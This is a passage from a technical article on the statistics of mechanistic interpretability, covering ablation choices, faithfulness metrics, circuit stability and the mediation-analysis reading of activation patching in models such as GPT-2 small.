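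The choice of comparison can also reverse a conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models, then ablated them on held-out prompts. For five of the tasks, ablating the task's circuit did clearly more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. But under one of their two discovery methods, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. A circuit for addition may therefore matter for addition without being specific to it.

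Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's effect is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a circuit produces 3.6 and −0.1. Dividing the totals gives a faithfulness of 3.5 ÷ 4.1, or 85 per cent. Dividing separately for each prompt gives 90 and −100 per cent, which average −5 per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this problem in real circuits. The relative error reached 20 on one sentence (a perfect circuit scores 0), although most sentences with the same template scored well. They traced such large errors mainly to prompts on which the full model's effect is close to zero, because dividing by it magnifies a small discrepancy.

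*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind any ablation experiment on a circuit, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which token positions to change, and what replacement value to use. No two of the seven earlier papers it compares made the same six choices. Faithfulness scores from different papers therefore often estimate different quantities, even for the same circuit.

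### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The replacement value affects the size of the measured effect, even though it looks like a technical detail. Suppose a head outputs 11 on half of the prompts and 9 on the other half, and the rest of the network passes this number on as its output. On a prompt where the head outputs 11, setting it to zero changes the network's output by 11, setting it to its average of 10 changes the output by 1, and copying in the 9 from a prompt of the other type changes it by 2.

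All three numbers are correct. Zero ablation measures the effect of deleting the head, including the loss of a constant 10 that carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation measures how much the output depends on the head's variation across prompts. Resample ablation, which replaces the head's value with its value on another input, measures how much of the difference between the two inputs reaches the output through the head.

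*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over a reference set and each prompt's deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study used zero ablation to test sensitivity to complete removal, and explicitly did not treat it as the one correct measure. Zero ablation is the natural choice for an engineer who plans to delete the head from a deployed model, but it is less suitable for learning what information the head carries.

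The reference set is also part of the estimand. Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across that set. If every reference sentence has the same grammar and only the names differ, the ablation removes information about the names but not the grammar. Averaging over random web pages would also remove much of the grammatical information.

In the example above, resampling from a random prompt changes the output by 0 or 2. The average change is 1, the same as under mean ablation, but this agreement depends on the rest of the network being linear. If the output were the squared distance between the head's value and 10, it would be 1 on every prompt. Mean ablation would reduce it to 0, while resampling would never change it. A separate problem is that mean ablation sets the head to an unrealistic activation, since the head never produces the average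 value of 10.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, on which a component has the values a and a′. With m as the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a, replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. For the head in the example, m is 10. On a prompt where the head produces 11, Δ is −2, so mean ablation has a dose of 0 and zero ablation a dose of −10. On a prompt where it produces 9, zero ablation has a dose of +10, so it amplifies the signal the researcher meant to delete. Mean ablation does not always have a dose of 0. If the values for some pair were 10.6 and 10.4, replacing 10.6 with 10 would be a dose of −5, because the formula divides by the small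 difference between the two values.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the effect of the dose in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various doses and measured the contributions of 81 later units. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of these 68 worked against the signal. Weakening the signal also weakened their opposition, which would look like compensation for damage in a single ablation. The amount of "self-repair" measured in a study therefore depends on a dose that the experimenter did not choose and that differs between prompts. The evidence comes from one task, and the linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and +1, but zero ablation can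 fall far outside this range.

Switching from zero to mean ablation changes the estimand, so it is not a robustness check in the strict sense. The FDA guideline reserves the term "sensitivity analysis" for analyses that target the same estimand. Agreement between the two results is still useful because it shows that a conclusion holds for both estimands, as it did when Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

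### Averaging over inputs and interventions

Amir Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a general formula for stating such estimands:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here D is a distribution of inputs, Π is a distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one intervention on one input. The researcher has to state all three because changing any of them changes θ.

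Asiaee's first experiment shows how much the choice of Π can matter. It used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 512 units in its second hidden layer. Four methods each compressed this layer to 64, 128 and 256 units, producing 12 smaller networks. Each test swapped each retained unit's value, with a fixed probability, for its value on another image. It made the matching swaps in the original network and checked whether both networks still predicted the same digit.

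When each unit had a one-half chance of being swapped, the best compressed network agreed with the original 68.9 per cent of the time, and none of the 12 could be certified as 90 per cent faithful. When the chance was one tenth, the same network scored 99.0 per cent. A network that kept 256 randomly chosen units scored 52.1 per cent on the harsher test and 95.4 per cent on the milder one. The milder test is therefore a much weaker check on whether the compression was well chosen, and a fidelity score is close to meaningless without its intervention distribution. The choice of Y also mattered, but only under the harsher test. In a separate comparison, fidelity was 0.674 when scored by matching predictions and 0.578 when scored by comparing predicted probabilities.

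The second experiment used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. It patched the clean outputs of selected heads into corrupted runs and measured how much of the original logit difference returned. A 3-head circuit recovered 0.964 of it and a 13-head circuit 0.972. The three heads are name movers, and their clean outputs already reflect all the earlier computation that identified the right name. Patching in these outputs therefore shows that they are enough to restore the answer, not that three heads can compute it alone. This is compatible with the result of Wang and colleagues, who needed 26 heads to reach 87 per cent, because they used a more demanding test in which the circuit had to work with almost everything else ablated.

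The recovery score also caps each prompt's value at 100 per cent. If a patch recovered 150 per cent of the behaviour on half of the prompts and 50 per cent on the rest, the plain average would be 100 per cent, but the score would be 75 per cent. The cap keeps the statistics simple but changes the estimand.

### Checking results as they arrive

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Interpretability researchers often look at the results after a few hundred runs and then decide whether to continue. This makes false alarms more likely, because a chance fluctuation could seem convincing at any look. Five equally spaced looks raise a test's false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

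A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true value. A researcher can therefore stop collecting data at any point, for any reason, without invalidating the guarantee. The simplest construction in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving larger samples smaller shares. At 2,000 runs, this widens the margin of error from about 0.03, for a sample size fixed in advance, to 0.07.

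A second construction is based on betting. A hypothetical gambler bets on each new result against the claim that the true average is, for instance, 0.90. If the claim is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The researcher rejects every value against which the gambler achieves this, and the remaining values form the interval. This method gives narrower intervals when results vary little, and it reduced the margin for the circuits to about 0.005. It needed 102 runs to certify that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90 per cent of the behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. The intervals for the 3-head and 13-head circuits still overlap slightly. Testing both circuits on the same prompts and analysing the differences would allow a sharper comparison.

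Researchers may also want to sample more heavily from interventions that seem likely to expose failures. To keep the estimand unchanged, the method weights each result by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the new sampling rule. An intervention sampled twice as often as Π specifies therefore counts half as much. In Asiaee's tests, this approach took longer than plain random sampling to certify good networks.

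These guarantees cover only the chosen score and distributions. Asiaee writes that the method addresses estimation but leaves open the identification problem of "whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure of interest". This uses "identification" more broadly than econometricians do. Full access already determines the average effect of the declared interventions, because a researcher could in principle run them all, but that average may not answer the question about mechanism that prompted the study.

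### Sampling error in a deterministic model

A network's output is fixed for a given prompt and intervention, so a margin of error reflects only which prompts and interventions the researcher sampled. If a claim concerns only 200 particular prompts and the researcher has run them all, the average has no sampling error. The average needs a margin of error when those 200 prompts are used to represent a larger population.

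The population also determines the effective sample size. According to Miller and colleagues, the indirect-object sentences come from 15 templates. Suppose an effect has a standard deviation of 1 across sentences from the same template, and its template averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100,000 sentences, the standard error for these 15 templates is about 1/√100,000, or 0.003. For a claim about templates in general, it is at least 0.5/√15, or 0.13, however many names the researcher inserts. Economists face the same problem when they survey thousands of pupils in 15 schools. Even the larger figure assumes that the 15 templates are a random sample, but researchers wrote them.

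### How much discovered circuits vary

Sampling error is more serious when the result is a circuit, because researchers usually rank components by their estimated effects and keep those above a cut-off. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 1,000 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to 1.6 per cent of the mean, so this variation alone would not make a large study unreliable. But even a small error can move a connection across the cut-off if its neighbours in the ranking have similar effects.

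Most circuit searches also replace the exact effects with approximations. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, which takes far less compute than patching them individually. With this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the original data set with replacement. They repeated the search on 100 such data sets for three tasks and three models, and compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average index was 0.561 with the bootstrap, 0.790 with newly generated data and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have an index of 0.561 if they shared about 72. Circuits were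 least stable under the bootstrap, which is surprising because it is meant to approximate the variation between fresh samples. The averages are not fully comparable, since one of the tasks had no paraphrased version. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, the index fell to 0.086 on one task and 0.071 on another. But the circuits were tiny. The index of 0.071 comes from two circuits, of nine and six connections, that shared one connection. Both of those circuits were also poor, disagreeing with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts.

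Some of these differences reflect a change in the estimand rather than instability. Replacing activations with their average instead of their value on another prompt changes the estimand, as does ranking connections by their median effect instead of their mean. A different circuit may then be the correct answer to a different question. But if two approximations to the same effect give different circuits, at least one of them is wrong. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting both resampling results and the effects of changing the intervention, and the two kinds of result need different interpretations.

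Li and Subramani found large disagreements between two gradient-based approximations. The two methods' circuits for the same tasks in the same models had an average index of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits made of larger units were more stable across prompts. For heads and whole MLPs, a median of 88.6 per cent of the components in a single prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of all the prompts' circuits. For individual neurons, the figure was 3.9 per cent.

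Better estimators can remove some of the variation. A popular version of attribution patching moves the input in small steps from corrupted to clean, and multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. Suppose an activation rises by 1 during the first half of the steps, when the gradient is 2, then stays constant while the gradient is 0. This method gives it a score of 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, although it changed the output by 2. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change in each step by the gradient for that step, which gives the correct score of 2. They drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 examples of each of three tasks, and compared the resulting circuits in four models. Across these experiments, the new method's circuits were at least about as stable as the older method's, and often more so.

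Circuits still differed between templates when Wu and colleagues found a separate one for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues' high score for paraphrases does not necessarily contradict this, because they averaged effects over many prompts before selecting a circuit, and an average can be stable even when it combines two mechanisms. More data would make such an average more precise without making it a better description of either group.

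### Claims about untested prompts

An estimand includes a target population, and researchers usually care about more prompts than they have tested. Joshi and colleagues point to transportability theory, which concerns when a causal effect found in one population holds in another. In the simplest case, the researcher measures the effect separately for each type of unit and reweights the results to match the mix of types in the new population.

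Suppose an ablation lowers a score by 2 on short prompts and by 0.5 on long ones. If 80 per cent of the test prompts are short, the average drop on the test set is 1.7. If only 20 per cent of users' prompts are short, the average drop for users is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. This calculation assumes that the ablation has the same average effect on short test prompts as on short user prompts, and likewise for long ones. It also requires both types to be in the test set. If a test set contains only English prompts and the model processes Korean ones differently, reweighting cannot give the effect on Korean prompts.

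Generalizing an effect to a new population is an easier problem in interpretability than in medicine, because researchers have full access to the model. Estimating a drug's effect in another country may require a new trial, but an interpretability researcher who has the new prompts can run the model on them. The problem remains for prompts that nobody has written yet, including rare ones on which a failure would be dangerous.

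An explanation can pass tests of its internal steps and still be wrong about inputs outside the test set. Suppose a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, an internal variable X₃ that copies X₁, and an output that copies X₃. A researcher wrongly believes that X₂ determines X₃ and tests this hypothesis only on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The hypothesis predicts the correct output for both. It also passes the usual test for a causal abstraction, because overwriting X₃ with 0 or 1 changes the output exactly as predicted. But on the input (1, 0), the hypothesis predicts an output of 0 and the network produces 1.

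The hypothesis was wrong about the mechanism even for the original inputs, but the error went undetected because X₁ always equalled X₂ in the test set. A confidence interval would not have helped, since agreement on the declared inputs was perfect. The researcher could have found the mistake by running inputs where the two variables differ, or could have limited the claim to cases where they are equal. Neither step rules out every error on new inputs, because for any finite test set there are networks that behave identically on it and differently on the next input.

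Reading the weights can justify a more general claim. In this small network, no connection leads from X₂ to the output, which proves that X₂ is irrelevant for every input. Such proofs are much harder in a language model, where nearly every component has some path to the output. Researchers therefore usually have to assume that the same mechanism operates on new prompts, and the results for different templates show how easily that assumption can fail. In one example from Wu and colleagues, patching a circuit obtained from one sentence was meant to encourage a plural verb, but in another sentence it encouraged a singular verb.

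Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, instead of having people judge which prompts belong together. A claim about the circuit would then apply to a defined population of prompts. However, they know of no principled way to tell which templates share a circuit, so researchers cannot yet use the definition to determine in advance whether a new prompt belongs to that population.

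## Direct and indirect effects in activation patching

Researchers can measure an effect precisely and still not know how it comes about. Economists have argued about this since the credibility revolution. In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, Deaton (2010) imagined the World Bank asking whether new railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. A natural experiment might give the average effect over some group of cities. But stations can reduce poverty in many ways that differ between cities, and the average does not show which ones worked where. Deaton wanted researchers to study why projects work, so that the Bank could predict where else they would work.

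Political scientists disagreed about whether experiments could answer that question. Green, Ha and Bullock (2010), in *Enough Already about "Black Box" Experiments*, argued that even sophisticated designs reveal nothing about mediation without strong assumptions. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, agreed that randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable is not enough, but thought mechanisms too important to abandon. Many researchers settle for indirect evidence. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 56 per cent of quantitative studies in three leading political science journals in 2021 estimated how effects differ between groups. Of the articles that reported such differences, 82 per cent treated them as information about mechanisms.

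Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, made progress by asking the easier question of whether a treatment works only through one proposed mechanism. In one of their examples, an experiment in Saudi Arabia told men how many other men approved of women working outside the home. The men became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and over the next five months the wives were more likely to apply for jobs. Kwon and Roth rejected the hypothesis that the sign-ups explained the whole effect. Among women whose husbands would not have signed them up with or without the information, it led at least 11 per cent to apply for jobs. The test assumes that the information discouraged nobody from signing up, but it does not require sign-ups to be as good as randomly assigned.

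Researchers use activation patching, like mediation analysis, to measure how much of an input's effect on a network's output passes through a given component. With full access to the network, they don't need the assumptions that made social scientists doubt mediation analysis, but they still have to choose which of several indirect effects to measure.

### What mediation analysis assumes

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech (T = 0) and the other as a threat to public order (T = 1). The outcome Y was the viewer's tolerance of the Klan's speeches and rallies, and the proposed mediator M was how important the viewer considered public order.

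Let M(t) be the mediator's value after report t, and Y(t, m) the outcome after report t with the mediator at m. The definitions are then:

- Total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Indirect effect: Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)), which changes the mediator but not the report
- Direct effect: Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)), which changes the report but not the mediator

The total effect equals the indirect effect under one report plus the direct effect under the other. In the experiment, the public-order report raised the importance of public order by 0.67 points and lowered tolerance by 0.54, although the second estimate had a standard error of 0.34. These two estimates are not enough to determine how much of the fall in tolerance came from the greater concern for public order.

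Imai, Keele and Yamamoto assumed sequential ignorability, which requires that the report each viewer saw be as good as random and that, among viewers of the same report, concern for public order also be as good as random. The experiment could ensure only the first. Conservative viewers, for example, may care more about public order and also have more sympathy for the Klan, which would confound the relationship between the mediator and the outcome.

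Randomising the mediator as well would remove this confounding but would still not identify the indirect effect. The effect's definition includes Y(1, M(0)), the tolerance of someone who watched the public-order report but has the level of concern they would have had after the other report. Nobody is ever in that position, so researchers assume cross-world independence, Y(a, m) ⫫ M(a′), which means that a person's outcomes under one treatment are unrelated to their mediator under the other.

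Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, use knee replacement surgery to show how this assumption can fail. The surgery might improve quality of life partly by making patients walk faster. They imagine a gene that slows walking only in people who have not had the surgery, because it cannot affect an artificial joint, and that worsens scarring only in people who have. The gene makes a patient's walking speed without surgery correlated with their quality of life with it. An ordinary trial could not detect this correlation, because each patient either has the surgery or does not.

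The result of an analysis can depend mostly on this assumption. Suppose that without surgery, half of the patients walk at a normal speed and 30 per cent report a good quality of life. With surgery, half report a good quality of life, whatever their walking speed. Under cross-world independence, surgery would raise the share reporting a good quality of life by 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points if each patient kept the walking speed they would have had without surgery. Without the assumption, Andrews and Didelez's bounds allow any effect from −30 to +70 points, even with an infinitely large sample and no ordinary confounding. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption "fundamentally metaphysical" because no experiment can validate it.

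### Running the mixed case

Robins and Greenland described how a crossover trial without carryover effects could check the assumption. Each person would undergo both treatments from the same starting state. Such trials are rarely possible with people, but separate runs of a network meet the condition. A researcher can therefore record M in one run, copy it into the other, and measure the mixed outcome.

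Activation patching therefore needs neither assumption. Overwriting the mediator disconnects it from whatever normally determines it, and researchers can run the mixed case directly instead of inferring its result from separate groups. Mediation analysis also assumes that the outcome depends on the mediator's value, not on how that value arose. This is doubtful when the mediator is an attitude that an experimenter has induced artificially, but it holds exactly in a network, because later layers receive only the activation values.

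Kwon and Roth's question also becomes easy to answer. If a component carries the whole difference between two inputs, copying its clean value into the corrupted run must give the clean output, and copying its corrupted value into the clean run must give the corrupted output. Checking this takes two patched runs for each pair of prompts.

### Noising, denoising and interaction

Researchers still have to choose between those two patched runs. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input, and Y the score, such as a logit difference. Denoising gives Y(a′, M(a)) and noising gives Y(a, M(a′)). Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive what each one measures:

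- Denoising: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- Noising: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- Difference: INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the sum of the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the interaction effect (INT), which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Noising measures this sum, while denoising measures only the pure indirect effect. The interaction is positive if the component matters more when the rest of the model is processing the clean input, and negative if it matters less. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same formula, which epidemiologists already used for what they call mediated interaction.

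The term "natural indirect effect" is used in two ways. Pearl's version changes the mediator while keeping the treatment at its baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the pure indirect effect. They follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who uses "natural" for the version with the treatment switched on, which Robins called the total indirect effect. A reader who assumes Pearl's definition would mistake their main result for its opposite.

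Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on which input is the baseline. The definitions above treat the corrupted input as the baseline and the clean input as the treatment. If the clean input is the baseline, noising measures the pure effect of the corruption, and denoising includes the interaction. The four runs and the size of the interaction stay the same. Noising and denoising therefore measure different effects, and neither is inherently the pure one.

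Two small circuits show how much the answers can differ. Each has two components, A and B, which are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The OR circuit outputs 1 if at least one component is 1, while the AND circuit outputs 1 only if both are. The table shows the results of patching A.

| | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted output | 0 | 0 |
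| Output after denoising A | 1 | 0 |
| Output after noising A | 1 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction effect | −1 | 1 |
| Noising effect | 0 | 1 |

In the OR circuit, noising A has no effect because B is enough to maintain the output. In the AND circuit, denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, used the same two circuits to warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

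*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of an AND circuit from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together. The drug cures the patient, but neither works alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero. The total effect is the sum of these two effects and their interaction, so here it consists entirely of interaction. Stating what percentage of the drug's effect passes through the protein would therefore be misleading, since the answer could be 0 or 100 depending on whether the interaction is counted as part of the indirect effect.

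### Interaction in the indirect-object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as its clean prompt but three different, unrelated names. The table shows the effects, in units of the logit difference, for some of the heads that Wang and colleagues had placed in the circuit. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

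| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
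| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run recovers about nine times as much of the logit difference as corrupting it in a clean run destroys. The noising effect of the name mover L9H6 is negative, so the model does slightly better when this head receives corrupted values. A search that kept the 26 heads with the largest noising effects would leave out L9H6. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

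Denoising misses most of a different group, the nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass information about its position to the S-inhibition heads. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the corrupted prompts, which contain no repeated name. Those prompts also don't contain the right answer, so a later head could not copy the answer even if the restored signal reached that head.

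The results therefore depend on the corrupted prompt as well as the direction of patching. When the corrupted prompts instead swapped the two names, the rankings from noising and denoising nearly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.919 (1 means identical rankings), but none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. With unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

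The effects also varied a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs was larger than its mean.

### Ablating groups of heads

Components ablated together can also interact. In the same experiments, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values on the corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68 and had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

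The heads outside the circuit explain the difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. They help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated. The model's normal logit difference on this task is about 3.6, so ablating all the heads probably leaves it roughly indifferent between the names, whereas ablating only the circuit makes it prefer the wrong one. The larger drop is therefore a poor measure of how much of the behaviour the circuit explains.

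Joint ablations also show that the "backup" heads do not all do the same thing. If a head takes over from the name movers, ablating the name movers should increase its effect. This happened with L10H2, whose noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from harming performance by 0.36 to improving it by 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, including L10H10 and L9H0, had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. These three do not compensate for the loss of the name movers, even though their negative interactions in the table look like signs of backup behaviour.

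MLPs can also overlap in this way. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLPs involved. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both at once lowered it by 1.107, so scoring them separately understates their combined effect.

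### When the interaction vanishes

Suppose the output is the product of a component's value M and the value B of everything that bypasses it. The clean input gives M = 3 and B = 2, so the output is 6. The corrupted input gives M = 1 and B = 1, so the output is 1. Denoising M raises the output from 1 to 3 × 1 = 3, an effect of 2, while noising M lowers it from 6 to 1 × 2 = 2, an effect of 4. The difference of 2 between these effects is the interaction, which equals the change in M multiplied by the change in B. If the output were the sum M + B, both effects would be 2 and there would be no interaction.

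The general formula has the same form:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component's output and in its bypass between the two inputs, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's output, averaged between those inputs. The interaction is zero if either the component's output or the bypass does not change, or if their effects on the model's output are additive. It tends to be small when the two inputs are very similar.

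This matches results from a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings (correlation 0.996). The same reasoning also explains why Vig and colleagues found little interaction across attention heads on prompts that differed by a single pronoun. But choosing similar prompts is not a general solution, because patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the prompts.

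Compiled models mostly lack interaction for another reason. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can test their methods against it. It stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass seldom feed into the same nonlinear operation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such programs. A circuit-finding method can therefore do well on compiled models without handling the interactions in trained ones.

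### The recanting witness

Suppose a treatment affects a patient's blood pressure, which influences both the mediator and the outcome. To isolate the path through the mediator, blood pressure would need its treated value where it influences the mediator and its untreated value where it influences the outcome. Epidemiologists call such a variable a recanting witness, because its two values would imply different things about whether the patient received the treatment. It makes the indirect effect impossible to identify. Andrews and Didelez explain that recording blood pressure does not help, since no patient has both values at once.

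In causal inference, a recanting witness is a variable that must take one value along the paths being studied and another along the remaining paths, which generally makes the path-specific effect impossible to estimate from data. Every component of a transformer has such a witness. The residual stream feeds each attention head and also carries the same information around it to later layers. In a network, though, researchers can use both values in the same run. Path patching changes the value that one component passes to another while leaving its other connections alone. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, describes this as intervening on a connection in the causal graph instead of on a component. Researchers can therefore compute a path-specific effect directly from its formal definition, by using clean values along the chosen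 paths and corrupted values everywhere else.

Path patching therefore replaces the identification problem with a choice among many estimands. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, there are four paths from the treatment to the outcome. When a researcher measures the effect along one path, each of the other three can carry its treated or untreated value, so the effect has eight versions, as *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes. With ten paths, each effect would have 2⁹ = 512 versions. The versions agree only when the paths do not interact.

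Epidemiologists also change the estimand, but they do so because they cannot identify the original one. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes separable effects, which are defined by a hypothetical split of the treatment into two parts, one acting through the mediator and the other directly. Researchers can identify these effects without assuming cross-world independence, but they have to believe that such a split makes sense. In a network, all versions of the estimand are available, so researchers have to choose among them based on the purpose of the study.

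Path patching is most useful when ordinary patching cannot distinguish two mechanisms. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two components, A and B. In the first mechanism, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and amplifies or dampens its signal. Patching A and B individually can give the same results for both mechanisms, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

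### Causes that single patches miss

If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, then removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses this standard philosophical example of overdetermination to argue that ablating components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. The OR circuit is the simplest form of overdetermination.

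Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. Backup heads that respond to damage are examples of preemption. Ablating the main head reveals them, so researchers can find them by ablating known components and searching again. With overdetermination, no single ablation shows researchers where to look.

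It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one remains detectable. Backup is also often incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect*, which found that backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, leaving about 30 per cent visible. The two MLPs in the year task also had substantial individual effects despite their overlap. But the negative noising effect of L9H6 shows that a component's contribution can disappear from a ranking.

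Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and adding its activation where it is not. This would find both components of an OR circuit or an AND circuit, but it can fail when a circuit combines OR and AND. Suppose the output requires D together with at least one of A and B, and all three change from 1 to 0 when the input is corrupted. Denoising A has no effect because D is still corrupted, and noising A has no effect because B is still 1. The pure effect, the noising effect and the interaction are all zero, although A is part of the mechanism. Ablating A and B together would reveal A's role.

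Mueller also warns that if A causes B and B causes C, A does not necessarily cause C. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. In mediation terms, the boulder's harmful direct effect and its beneficial indirect effect through ducking cancel out. A circuit diagram in which A affects B and B affects the output therefore does not show that A affects the output.

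Requiring every component to affect the output can leave gaps in the explanation, however. An earlier study of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but the study's circuit showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit ran from detectors of individual numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. Researchers need these local effects to explain how a model builds a concept, but may not need them to decide which components to delete.

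### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. They follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, which distinguishes the interaction from pure mediation and gives it its own medical meaning. In epidemiology, an interaction can reverse an effect. For example, one study associated alcohol with more infections with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and fewer in older people.

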